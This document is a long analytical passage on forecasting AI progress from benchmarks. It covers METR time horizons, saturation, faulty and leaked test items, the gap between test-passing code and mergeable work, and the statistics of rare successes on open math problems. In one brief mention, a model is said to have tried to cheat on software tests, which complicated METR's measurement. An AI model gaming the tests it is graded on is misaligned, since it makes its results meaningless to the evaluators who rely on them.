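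| Models from | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks | Horizon reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6 times | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times | February 2027 |

The same measurement method gives dates almost a year and a half apart, depending on which models the forecaster leaves out. The gap remains in later data. Poleg's chart of METR's results up to April 2026 gives a doubling time of about 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023.

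There are good arguments for using either the longest or the shortest record in the table. The long record has more models and gives the forecaster less room to pick a convenient start date. The short record matters more if something changed in 2024, when companies began releasing models trained to reason at length before answering. But when Kwa and colleagues fitted a line to 2024 and 2025 alone, they had only seven leading models and put little confidence in the result.

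Some of the speed-up may also come from measuring task difficulty in human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated from the data how human time converts into difficulty for AI systems. The resulting curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 20-minute task is hardly more difficult for AI than a five-minute one. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4o, from 2024, had a horizon of under ten minutes, so a trend line that starts in that year includes some of the easy doublings.

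The flat stretch can't explain all of the apparent speedup. The horizon rose from an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later. Both models are beyond the flat stretch, and the growth between them works out to a doubling about every 113 days. Progress since 2024 seems to have been faster than the long-run trend, but the 89-day figure is much less certain than its precision suggests.

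A single new model can't show which trend is right either. Claude Opus 4.6 came out about ten weeks after Opus 4.5. The slow trend implied a horizon of roughly seven hours for it, and the fast trend roughly nine. METR measured 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*), which includes both predictions.

### Floors and ceilings

Scores near zero are weak evidence about future scores. A score of exactly 0% has no finite log-odds, so the forecaster can't place it on the line. At 2%, the time until models do well on a benchmark depends almost entirely on its slope. If capability rises by 0.55 units a year, the best score goes from 2% to 50% in three and a half years on a benchmark with a slope of 2, but in 14 months on one with a slope of 6. The first few low scores fit either slope. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates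 the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason, since hardly any model had yet done well on them.

*FrontierCS 2* records how far each attempt fell short of a human reference solution, which distinguishes a near miss from a hopeless attempt even though both are failures. This only works for tasks with a meaningful partial score, and a wrong answer to a FrontierMath problem doesn't have one.

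Guessing gives 25% on a test with four options per question, so a model that scores 30% has learned very little. The usual correction is to rescale the score so that guessing counts as zero, which turns 30% into (30 − 25)/75, or about 7%. This lowers the log-odds from −0.85 to −2.6. A forecaster who skips this step would think the model is much closer to success than it is.

At the top of the scale, a single problem can move the curve. A score of 97.6% on about forty problems means one failure. A second failure would have lowered the log-odds from 3.7 to about 3.0, while a perfect score would have made them infinite. The Tier 4 results from September therefore show that the best system had passed the 74% forecast by a wide margin, but not how far its ability went beyond the test.

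Benchmark designers try to leave room for AI systems to improve, but they have trouble guessing how much they need. In a podcast by Epoch AI, Tom Adamczewski describes MirrorCode, a benchmark in which an AI system must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The designers can raise the difficulty by choosing larger programs, but AI systems saturated many of the early tasks before the benchmark was released. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking team, is less worried and cites GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions from late 2023 that in his view lasted about two years. He adds that a benchmark saturated on its first day is still informative. It does show what AI can do now, but it gives forecasters no trend to extend.

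### The Y-axis problem

A benchmark chart also has no natural unit on its vertical axis, which is called the Y-axis problem. Ten more points may not mean the same gain in ability at the bottom of the scale as in the middle, because scores depend on how many problems the designers happened to put at each level of difficulty.

A benchmark score can jump even when the AI system being tested improves at a constant rate. Suppose a system's ability rises by one level a year, and it takes two tests of 100 problems each. The first test has ten problems at each of ten levels, so the score rises by ten points a year. The second has 82 problems at level five and two at each of the other levels, so the score rises to 8% over four years, jumps to 90% in the fifth, and takes five more years to reach 100%. A straight line in log-odds through the scores for the first and fourth years would predict 12% for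 the fifth. After the jump, many people would wrongly conclude that progress had suddenly accelerated.

Converting scores to log-odds doesn't fix this, because it stretches the two ends of every scale in the same way, regardless of where the problems lie. Tier 4 may have had a cluster of similar problems. The rise from 48% to 97.6% in four months could reflect faster progress in mathematics, one new skill that made many similar problems solvable, the corrections, or some mixture. Distinguishing these explanations requires checking which problems were newly solved and what they have in common.

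Combining many benchmarks helps somewhat, since a cluster of similarly difficult problems in one may fall in a gap in another. It would help more if designers worked independently, but most aim for problems slightly beyond the best models of the day, so their tests may well share the same gaps and clusters.

A large part of a time horizon's appeal is its natural unit. Fithian's flat stretch shows that the scale can still be uneven, because equal multiples of human time are not equal steps in difficulty for a machine.

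### Faulty items, leaked answers and changed tests

Grading errors in a benchmark can lower the highest achievable score without anyone noticing. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from open-source software projects. In each, an AI system must fix a real bug, and tests check the repair. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. Those problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so if their tests rejected every correct solution, even a perfect programmer would score only about 84%.

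A forecaster who assumes a ceiling of 100% will then mistake the flattening of the curve for a slowdown in progress. A best score of 80% has log-odds of 1.4, but if the ceiling is 84%, that score is 95% of the maximum, with log-odds of 3.0. The audit covered only problems that models failed, so it doesn't show how many of the problems they passed are faulty. Tests that accept wrong solutions would raise scores instead.

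Leaked answers push scores up as well. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the SWE-bench problems during training. Because of this and the flawed tests, the company concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. Leaks especially distort trends, because newer models have had more chances to see the answers, so the error grows over time.

METR keeps most of its tasks private and can check for leaks by leaving out the public ones. This changes the 50% horizon by no more than 5% to 10% for most models, but for Claude Opus 4.6 it cuts the horizon from about 12 hours to just over seven. Almost all of the difference comes from RE-Bench, a group of five public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR considers the results genuine. If they are, the sample was small enough for a few tasks that suited one model to add nearly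 five hours to its horizon.

The software around a model can also change its score. An AI agent needs a harness, a program that gives it tools and feeds results back to it. When METR moved to a new harness in January 2026, GPT-4o's horizon on the old tasks fell from 9 minutes to 6, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Only some of these differences were larger than chance would produce. The new tasks had a greater effect on the trend. With both the new harness and the new tasks, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lowering the early values and raising the later ones made the trend steeper, so the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 even though no new models were added.

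### Too few long tasks

To measure a horizon well, METR needs tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't, and it is running out of the second kind. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for only five of these. Five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR warns on its tracker that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

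When long tasks are scarce, the fitted curve depends on results far from the 50% point used to estimate a model's time horizon. METR tested this on Claude Opus 4.6 by changing the data so that the model passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes. The estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. A logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks, so even a few flatten the fit, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Reasonable alternatives to the logistic curve lower recent horizons by up to 35%.

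Errors in the task lengths probably also inflate the longest horizons. METR estimates that 80% of its researchers' guesses are within a factor of four of the true length. In any list of such guesses, some tasks rank among the longest only because someone guessed too high. METR's rough correction would reduce the leading horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

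METR (2026) gave no reliable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, tested in June 2026, because the result depended too much on how evaluators counted the model's attempts to cheat. In November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and finds that some abilities are still improving exponentially. Longer tasks let evaluators measure longer horizons, but they also require more human working time, so each doubling of the horizon makes the next measurement more expensive.

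### Where extrapolation has done well

Even so, a trend can be more reliable than the points on it. If every task in METR's set is twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles and ln h rises by the same amount for every model. The line moves up, but its slope, and therefore the doubling time, stays the same. Kwa and colleagues trust the trend more than any one horizon for this reason. They note that even a tenfold error would only move the forecast dates. At a doubling time of 207 days, the dates would move by a little under two years.

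In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) independently reanalysed METR's data, allowing for failed human attempts and uncertain task lengths. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while some assumptions changed the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. That would have led METR to underestimate the length of long tasks more than short ones, which could change the doubling time too.

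The exponential shape has held up as well. From 2019 to early 2025, the best horizon grew from two seconds to nearly two hours, and an exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. In the nine months after the paper, horizons grew about sixfold, according to a January note by one of its main authors (METR, 2026). The 207-day trend had implied growth of only two and a half times. Extending the trend therefore underestimated progress, but it was still more accurate than expecting progress to stall because it had already lasted six years.

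The common ability scale has the better record. On Epoch's point scale, the 0.55 units a year that Ho and colleagues measured in 2025 equal roughly 13 to 16 points, depending on which release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet serves as the anchor. Epoch puts the pace since late 2024 at 14 points a year. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some of these periods overlap with the data behind the original estimate, so this is only a partial test. Still, the pace stayed close to the forecast in a year when Tier 4 went from 5% to saturation. The best reason for a forecaster to use the scale is that an average over dozens of tests is much steadier than any single test.

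The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR studied Anthropic's research for 11 weeks and found that the company's own version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Readers can check little of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The speed-up comes from internal models that Anthropic has not released. A public index can include such models only after their release, so a forecaster who extends it may be using a record that is already several months behind.

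## From benchmark scores to real work

A forecaster who correctly predicts next year's benchmark scores still has to work out what AI systems with those scores could do in a job. In early 2025, the best models could resolve 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. Around the same time, METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to finish their work when they could use AI tools. METR (2026) later wrote that the slowdown had surprised its researchers and other experts, partly because of those benchmark scores.

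Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability that people take it to measure. A driving test in an empty car park would have low construct validity as a test of city driving, even if the examiner marked it carefully. A forecaster mainly needs to know whether the gap between benchmark performance and real work is stable. If AI systems always reach a given level of real work two years after they reach it on a benchmark, the benchmark is still an excellent guide to when they will do that work. If the gap keeps widening, forecasters may learn very little from rising scores about when systems will be able to do the work.

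### What gradable tasks leave out

Benchmark designers need tasks that a program can grade the same way every time. SWE-bench Verified, as Epoch AI explains, checks each repair with two sets of tests, one that should start passing after the repair and one that should pass both before and after. OpenAI points out that people originally wrote the benchmark's bug reports and tests for one another, often during long discussions, so the reports and tests do not always specify a clear task for someone working alone.

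Kwa and colleagues list five ways in which METR's tasks differ from real work. A program scores every task, which leaves less room for judgement about what counts as a good result. No task involves other agents. Few tasks limit a resource that the system could waste, and few penalize a single mistake. The environment rarely changes unless the system changes it.

Benchmark tasks also require little knowledge of a particular project, while employees rely on such knowledge constantly. METR tested the effect of this knowledge with a handful of tasks from one of its own code repositories. On the four tasks that both groups attempted, the people who maintained the code finished 5 to 18 times faster than skilled contractors who were new to it. One task was to add simple comments to ten files. A maintainer needed five minutes and a contractor needed 93, while three AI models failed all of about 30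 attempts.

Overall, the models' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. A two-hour time horizon measured with contractors could therefore correspond to only 7 to 24 minutes of a maintainer's work. The exact ratio is uncertain because the data cover only a few tasks and three models from 2024, but a forecaster who takes "two hours" to mean two hours of an experienced employee's time probably expects too much of the models.

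The horizon also depends on the field. One of the METR paper's main authors wrote in his January note that horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, while horizons for visual computer work are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceive images poorly. He also notes that in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance jobs, a job's price did not predict whether a model could do it. Price ought to reflect the hours a job takes, and he does not know why the usual relationship between length and difficulty does not hold there.

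### Messy tasks

METR tried to measure some of these differences. Its raters scored the longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, properties METR expected to be common in real work and to affect AI performance. The factors include whether the task comes from real life without simplification, whether a careless mistake would do permanent damage, whether the system has to seek out information, and whether it faces an opponent that exploits its weaknesses. A task gets one point for each factor that applies.

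The tasks scored 3.2 out of 16 on average, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

Messy tasks tend to be long, so directly comparing messy and tidy tasks would mix the effects of messiness and length. Kwa and colleagues therefore predicted each task's success rate from its length, then checked whether messiness explained the difference between the predicted and actual rates. Each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8.1 percentage points. Messiness explained only a quarter of the variation in these differences (R² = 0.25).

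METR also split the tasks into a messier half and a tidier half, and no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that this should have been METR's headline result, because the messier tasks are closer to what software engineers do. METR instead emphasises the trend. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success rates on tasks shorter than an hour rose by 40 percentage points in both halves, and METR found no plateau in the messier half.

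Witkin's claim is about how good the models were and METR's is about how fast they were improving, so both can be right. The 30% figure overstates the effect of messiness because the messier tasks are also longer. A more serious problem with METR's answer is that even its messier half includes no task that scores above 8 points for messiness. Similar trends in the two halves are therefore weak evidence about work that would score 12.

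The penalty of 8.1 points may not last either. METR chose the factors partly because they seemed to be hard for the models of the time, which probably exaggerates the penalty and makes it a poor guide to later models. Some kinds of mess even raise a model's success rate. METR took a task that involved searching through documents, replaced the file and folder names with meaningless ones, and reworded the question. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 model rose from 34% to 50%. The original question mentioned an "AR report", and o1 often searched for that exact phrase, failed to find it because the file had a slightly different name, and guessed. Without the phrase, it searched more widely.

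### Code that passes its tests

A more direct way to measure the gap is to check whether anybody could use an AI system's finished work. METR's *Research Update* (2025) did this with 18 issues from two large open-source projects. Human maintainers had spent an average of 1.3 hours on each issue. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of its attempts, but METR examined 15 of the attempts by hand and found none ready to merge into the project's code.

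Only four of those 15 attempts had passed the tests, and none of the four was fit to merge. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting or similar problems. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each one, about a third of the time the whole job had taken. The study was good evidence of a gap between passing tests and being fit to merge, but it measured the size of that gap very roughly. With only four cases, the true share of test-passing work that is fit to merge could still be as high as about 50%.

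METR's larger study in 2026 used SWE-bench Verified, and this time the judges were project maintainers. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They didn't know whether a person or an AI model had written each change. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR divided every acceptance rate by 0.68 to allow for their strictness and inconsistency. For example, if they accepted 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score would be 50%.

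Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were 24 percentage points below the automatic scores on average. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. They rejected some for poor style, but others broke other parts of the code or did not fix the bug.

METR assumed that maintainers would have rejected every change that failed the tests. It checked this on 27 issues and found only one where the tests had failed a valid change. OpenAI's audit found many more faulty tests among the problems that models often fail, so the assumption may undercount the changes maintainers would accept and somewhat overstate the gap.

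METR converted both sets of results into time horizons. The ratios below come from the rounded times. METR itself gives a ratio of roughly 7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Model | Horizon by automatic tests | Horizon by maintainers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes | 9 |
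| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes | 6 |

The tests overstate every model's horizon, but the ratios follow no steady trend. It is equally unclear from the scores whether the gap is growing. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the automatic scores, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that led the field at their release, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, the maintainers' scores rose faster than the automatic ones.

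METR doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what the models could do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review. The newest model in the study came out in September 2025, so the gap could be quite different for current models.

### Research questions with no answer key

An open-ended research question has no tests to pass. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with internet access, six days, $3,000 of model credit and further credit for computing. The agent had to write a paper good enough for a top conference, and it could not look up the answer because the original papers were unpublished. The original researchers,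 who had spent months on the same question, then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

The two papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, which are clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering without human help but showed poor research judgement. They proposed sensible hypotheses, tested them on small or artificial datasets, and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and finished with more than half of their model credit unspent.

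The agents sent their drafts to automated reviewers dozens of times, and the agents' own review process never recommended acceptance. These reviews raised many of the objections that the human reviewers made later, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing findings. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software and saw nearly all the same failures.

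Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate. The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues accept the risk of bias because blind peer review has problems of its own. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Developers who use blind review can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the acceptances.

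METR's messiness analysis would have predicted failure here. The average METR task scores 3.2 points for messiness. If a research paper scored 12, the expected success rate would be about 71 percentage points lower, so an agent that always succeeded on average tasks would succeed on papers less than 30% of the time. This estimate extrapolates the regression well beyond the messiest task in its data, so its agreement with two rejected papers is only suggestive.

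### Beginners in a biology laboratory

In biology, a system that gives the right answer may still be of little use to someone who has to do the lab work by hand. Language models outperform experts on written tests of biological knowledge and of planning and correcting laboratory procedures, but those tests don't measure whether a beginner would ask the right questions or manage to follow the advice.

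*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of whether language models help novices with biology laboratory work. The 153 participants attempted a series of laboratory tasks related to virology. One group could use language models from mid-2025 and the other had only the internet. The researchers registered their analysis plan before they learned which participants belonged to which group.

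In the group with language models, 5.2% completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the other group, a difference that chance could easily produce. The group with language models did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. So few people finished the series that the trial could have missed a moderate benefit, and it cannot show what newer models would do.

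Trials like this one and METR's trial with developers measure what people achieve with AI help. They are good evidence about whether current systems are useful, but weaker evidence about automation. Even if current systems slow experts down, systems built a few years later might do the whole job without them.

### Benchmarks and gaps

Some forecasters try to include in their forecasts the parts of real work that benchmarks leave out. The best-known example is the timelines supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. The supplement used a method called "benchmarks and gaps" to estimate when there would be a "superhuman coder", an AI system that could do the coding work of an AI company's best engineers faster and more cheaply.

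The forecasters started with RE-Bench, the set of machine-learning tasks that take people about eight hours each, and estimated when AI systems would match the best human scores. Next, they listed what RE-Bench leaves out. Their gaps included longer projects, larger and more complicated codebases, work without ready-made feedback, several projects at once, specialised skills, and lower cost and higher speed. They then estimated how long AI developers would need to close each gap, and added those times to the date of saturation:

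T = S + G₁ + G₂ + … + Gₙ,

where T is the arrival date, S is the saturation date and each G is the time needed for one gap. Because every term is uncertain, a computer draws a random value for each from the forecaster's range, adds them up, and repeats this thousands of times. The supplement also shortened the later gaps, on the assumption that AI systems would already be speeding up research by then.

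Suppose, for illustration, that saturation is due in January 2027 and there are six gaps, each with a median of four months and an 80% range of one to 16 months. Adding the medians gives two years, or January 2029, but this underestimates the median total because each of these gaps can run over its median by much more than it can fall short. If the gaps are independent and lognormally distributed, the median total is about three years, with an 80% range of roughly one and a half to six years.

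The total also depends on whether developers close the gaps one after another. If they worked on all six at once and made the same progress on each, the median would be only about 15 months. A forecaster who adds the gaps should therefore count only the extra time each one needs after the earlier ones close.

The main objection is that the gap estimates are guesses. Nobody has measured how long it takes to go from eight-hour tasks with instant feedback to large projects without it, and running a simulation thousands of times adds no evidence. The list of gaps is also open-ended, since a forecaster can always add another or decide that two overlap. The saturation date has the most data behind it but the least influence on the forecast. In the example above, moving it by three months hardly matters when the range for the gaps is more than four years.

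One can reply that leaving out a gap is also a guess, because it assumes the gap will take no time to close. A written list lets critics say which estimates they reject, and researchers can later replace some of the guesses with measurements. These are good reasons to list the gaps, but they do not make the resulting date precise.

A small survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute supports the idea that the gaps between benchmarks and real work matter more than the benchmarks themselves. Eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029. The median was 20% for the experts and 8% for the superforecasters. Both groups said they would learn little from AI systems beating people on RE-Bench, since many already expected it by 2027. When they imagined AI systems beating researchers on month-long, open-ended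 projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely moved, to 20.5%. One participant said that RE-Bench does not capture novelty and open-ended planning well.

The AI Futures Project has since built a model based on time horizons, but the model still depends on a judgement nobody can check yet. According to the January note, changing one parameter, which controls how quickly the horizon's doublings speed up or slow down, can move the date of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

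### Estimating the discount

A forecaster can measure how much to discount a benchmark score by having people judge a sample of the work a system has already produced. METR's 2026 study is a good model. People who would have to use the work judge a sample that passed the benchmark, mixed with accepted human work, without knowing which is which. If a system passes 60% of the tasks, and the judges accept its passing work half as often as they accept the human work, the adjusted score is 30%.

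A discount on time horizons can be converted into a delay. If the horizon on real work is k times shorter than on the benchmark, and horizons double every d days, real work lags the benchmark by d × log₂(k) days. METR's sevenfold ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is 2.8 doublings, which means a delay of about 19 months at the long-run doubling time of 207 days, or eight months at the faster doubling time of 89 days.

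The messiness results allow a similar calculation. Success rates on short tasks rose by 40 percentage points in 28 months, or 1.4 points a month, so a penalty of 8.1 points equals nearly six months of progress. At that rate, work with a messiness score of 12 would lag about four years behind the average METR task. The estimate is crude because it assumes that the penalty stays the same far outside the data and that progress continues at its 2023 to 2025 pace.

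All these calculations assume a constant discount. A change in the rate of progress would matter much more than an error in the starting level. In an example by Kwa and colleagues that starts from o1's horizon, halving the starting value delays a one-month horizon by only 0.6 years, but making each doubling take twice as long delays it by 4.8 years. Repeating a study like METR's with newer models would therefore be more useful than measuring the discount for the old ones more precisely.

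Jobs that demand high reliability need a larger discount. If a model has a 50% horizon of one hour and the slope used in the earlier example, METR's curve implies a 98% horizon of about 39 seconds. That number is unreliable because the curve is least trustworthy at its ends. According to an estimate in the January note, measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very varied tasks in each range of lengths, almost none of them faulty.

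### Why the discount may shrink or grow

Many faults in AI-written code look fixable. METR expects that better instructions would solve many problems with style and project conventions, and the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mainly in code quality. AI models may also become good enough at judging such qualities to provide a training signal. Projects could also change their standards as AI systems write and review more of the code.

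Benchmark scores may also overstate real ability. Companies train models heavily on tasks that a program can check, which may raise scores faster than the quality of other work. To avoid this problem, benchmark designers have to make their tasks more realistic than the companies' own training tasks, which is difficult. The need for human help may also fall more slowly than one would expect from the scores. According to the January note, a system that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take more work.

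The discount seems more likely to shrink for routine software than for research. A missing test or a badly formatted file is easy to point out and correct. But the agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied received repeated feedback on what was wrong with their papers and still did not change course. A forecaster should therefore estimate the discount separately for each kind of work, and not assume that progress on a research project's code will bring equal progress on the research.

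## Estimating the chance of rare successes

The methods in the last two sections need scores high enough to plot or discount. On the hardest problems, an AI system may succeed once in fifty attempts or never. Before extending any trend, a forecaster has to estimate the system's real chance of success from those results.

### What a run of failures rules out

Suppose a system has the same chance p of solving each of n problems and fails them all. The probability of this is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability is 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, this is close to 3/n unless n is small. After 30 failures the true rate could still be almost 10%, and it takes 300 failures to bring the bound down to 1%.

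*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a benchmark where such small numbers matter. It has 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, each of which an AI system must prove or disprove in Lean. Bloom chose them as the most difficult and interesting of the 652 unsolved problems on his website.

Five AI models had one attempt at each conjecture. Four of them, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, solved none, so each could have a true success rate of up to about 4%. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.4% to 10%. These ranges overlap so much that the results barely distinguish the models. If Astra and one of the others were equally good and had two successes between them, Astra would have both about a quarter of the time.

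A forecaster who needs a single number can use Laplace's rule, (s + 1)/(n + 2), where s is the number of successes. It gives 1.4% for the models that solved nothing and 4.3% for Astra. The rule assumes that every success rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely before the test, which is optimistic for problems that mathematicians have failed to solve for decades.

All these formulas assume that trials are independent, but the 68 conjectures are not. Seven of them concern Sidon sets (sets of whole numbers whose pairwise sums are all different), and a single insight might settle several of these. Three others are rival answers to one question, so at most one can be true. The uncertainty is therefore somewhat larger than the formulas indicate.

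More trials help only if they test the relevant kind of problem. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, an earlier project attempted all 353 Erdős statements then available in a public Lean collection and resolved nine. The interval for its success rate is narrower, about 1% to 5%, but nobody had selected those statements for difficulty or interest.

### The budget behind a score

Every attempt in the benchmark stops after $300 of computing or 72 hours of work, so Astra's score of 3% measures what it can do within those limits. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch's software charged for it at an older model's rates. Astra actually cost about twice as much, so its failed attempts went over the limit and cost between $545 and $572. In another attempt, Astra disproved problem 1 for $405. Adamczewski and Bloom excluded this result because it was over the limit. Including it would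 have raised the score from two problems to three.

They ran further attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets and different software settings. The table gives the results of all attempts, including the original run.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
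| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 other problems | 0 of 172 | |

The original run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per solved problem. All attempts together cost over $220,000, so the three extra problems cost about $67,000 each. Some of that money went on solving the same problems again, but those repeats show that Astra's success on problems 74 and 126 was not luck, which the single run could not establish.

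The 172 failures suggest that the average success rate on the other 56 problems is below about 2%. The rate on any single problem is much less certain, because three failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 63%. Problem 548 could easily have ended up in the last row of the table. If Astra has a one in three chance of solving that problem, three attempts would all fail about 30% of the time.

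The requirement for a Lean proof also lowers the scores. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of the unit distance conjecture, where the written disproof was 18 pages long and the Lean version was 1.2 million lines. A model could find a correct argument but run out of money while formalising it.

By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems (25%), according to the benchmark's results page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). This is far above Astra's interval of 0.4% to 10%. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release. The result doesn't contradict the interval, which described one model with one attempt and $300 per problem, whereas OpenAI used an unreleased model and may have made many attempts. But as a forecast for the autumn, the interval would have been far too low.

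The same thing happened with qtBench, a set of 29 open problems in algebraic combinatorics, where a system must find a simple rule that explains a given family of polynomials. Cainelli, Iraci and colleagues (2026) created the benchmark believing that public models would solve none of it. In *AI Discovery in Combinatorics*, they gave GPT-6 Astra two hours on each problem and accepted none of its answers, which puts the upper bound on its success rate at about 10%. OpenAI then returned proposed solutions to 21 of the problems from its internal models, and the researchers consider ten of them genuine, which is 34% of the set.

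### Repeated attempts and uneven difficulty

If a system solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt independently has a 3% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 26% in ten attempts and 95% in a hundred. To benefit from the extra attempts, the user needs a checker that can pick out the correct answer, as Lean can for formal proofs.

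The formula works for one problem, but it often overestimates pass@k when a forecaster puts in the average p for a whole benchmark. Suppose an AI system solves 10% of a benchmark in one attempt. If every problem has p = 10%, ten attempts at each will solve 65% of them, but if a tenth of the problems have p = 100% and the rest have p = 0%, ten attempts will still solve only 10%. For a given average p, uneven difficulty always lowers pass@k, because each extra attempt at a problem adds less than the one before and extra attempts at easy problems are wasted.

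Astra's results are close to the second case. It succeeded in 14 of 192 attempts on 61 Erdős problems, or 7.3%. If every problem had that success rate, Astra would have solved around 13 of them with about three attempts at each. It solved five, and ten of its 14 successes came from two problems that it solved on every attempt.

GPT-5 Pro showed the same pattern a year earlier. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, it solved six of 48 problems in each of two runs. It solved four problems in both runs, for a total of eight different problems. If all 48 had been equally difficult for the model, the two runs should have solved about 11 different problems, with fewer than one in common on average.

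More attempts can also stop producing new successes. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* pooled 127 runs by various models, which together solved 165 of 290 problems, or 57%. Epoch estimated that with further runs, the share solved would level off below 70%. That limit applied only to the models of the time, and a newer model has since nearly saturated the benchmark's hardest tier.

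### The power law for repeated sampling

When problems differ in difficulty, the share solved often rises with the number of attempts in a regular way. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, found that over several orders of magnitude it roughly follows

−ln S = a·k^(−b),

where S is the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, and a and b are positive constants fitted to the data. In one of their experiments, an open model solved 15.9% of a set of software bugs with one attempt each and 56% with 250. If every bug had been equally difficult, 40 attempts would have solved 99.9%. Fitting the formula to these two points gives a = 1.84 and b = 0.21, and predicts about 70% for 2,500 attempts.

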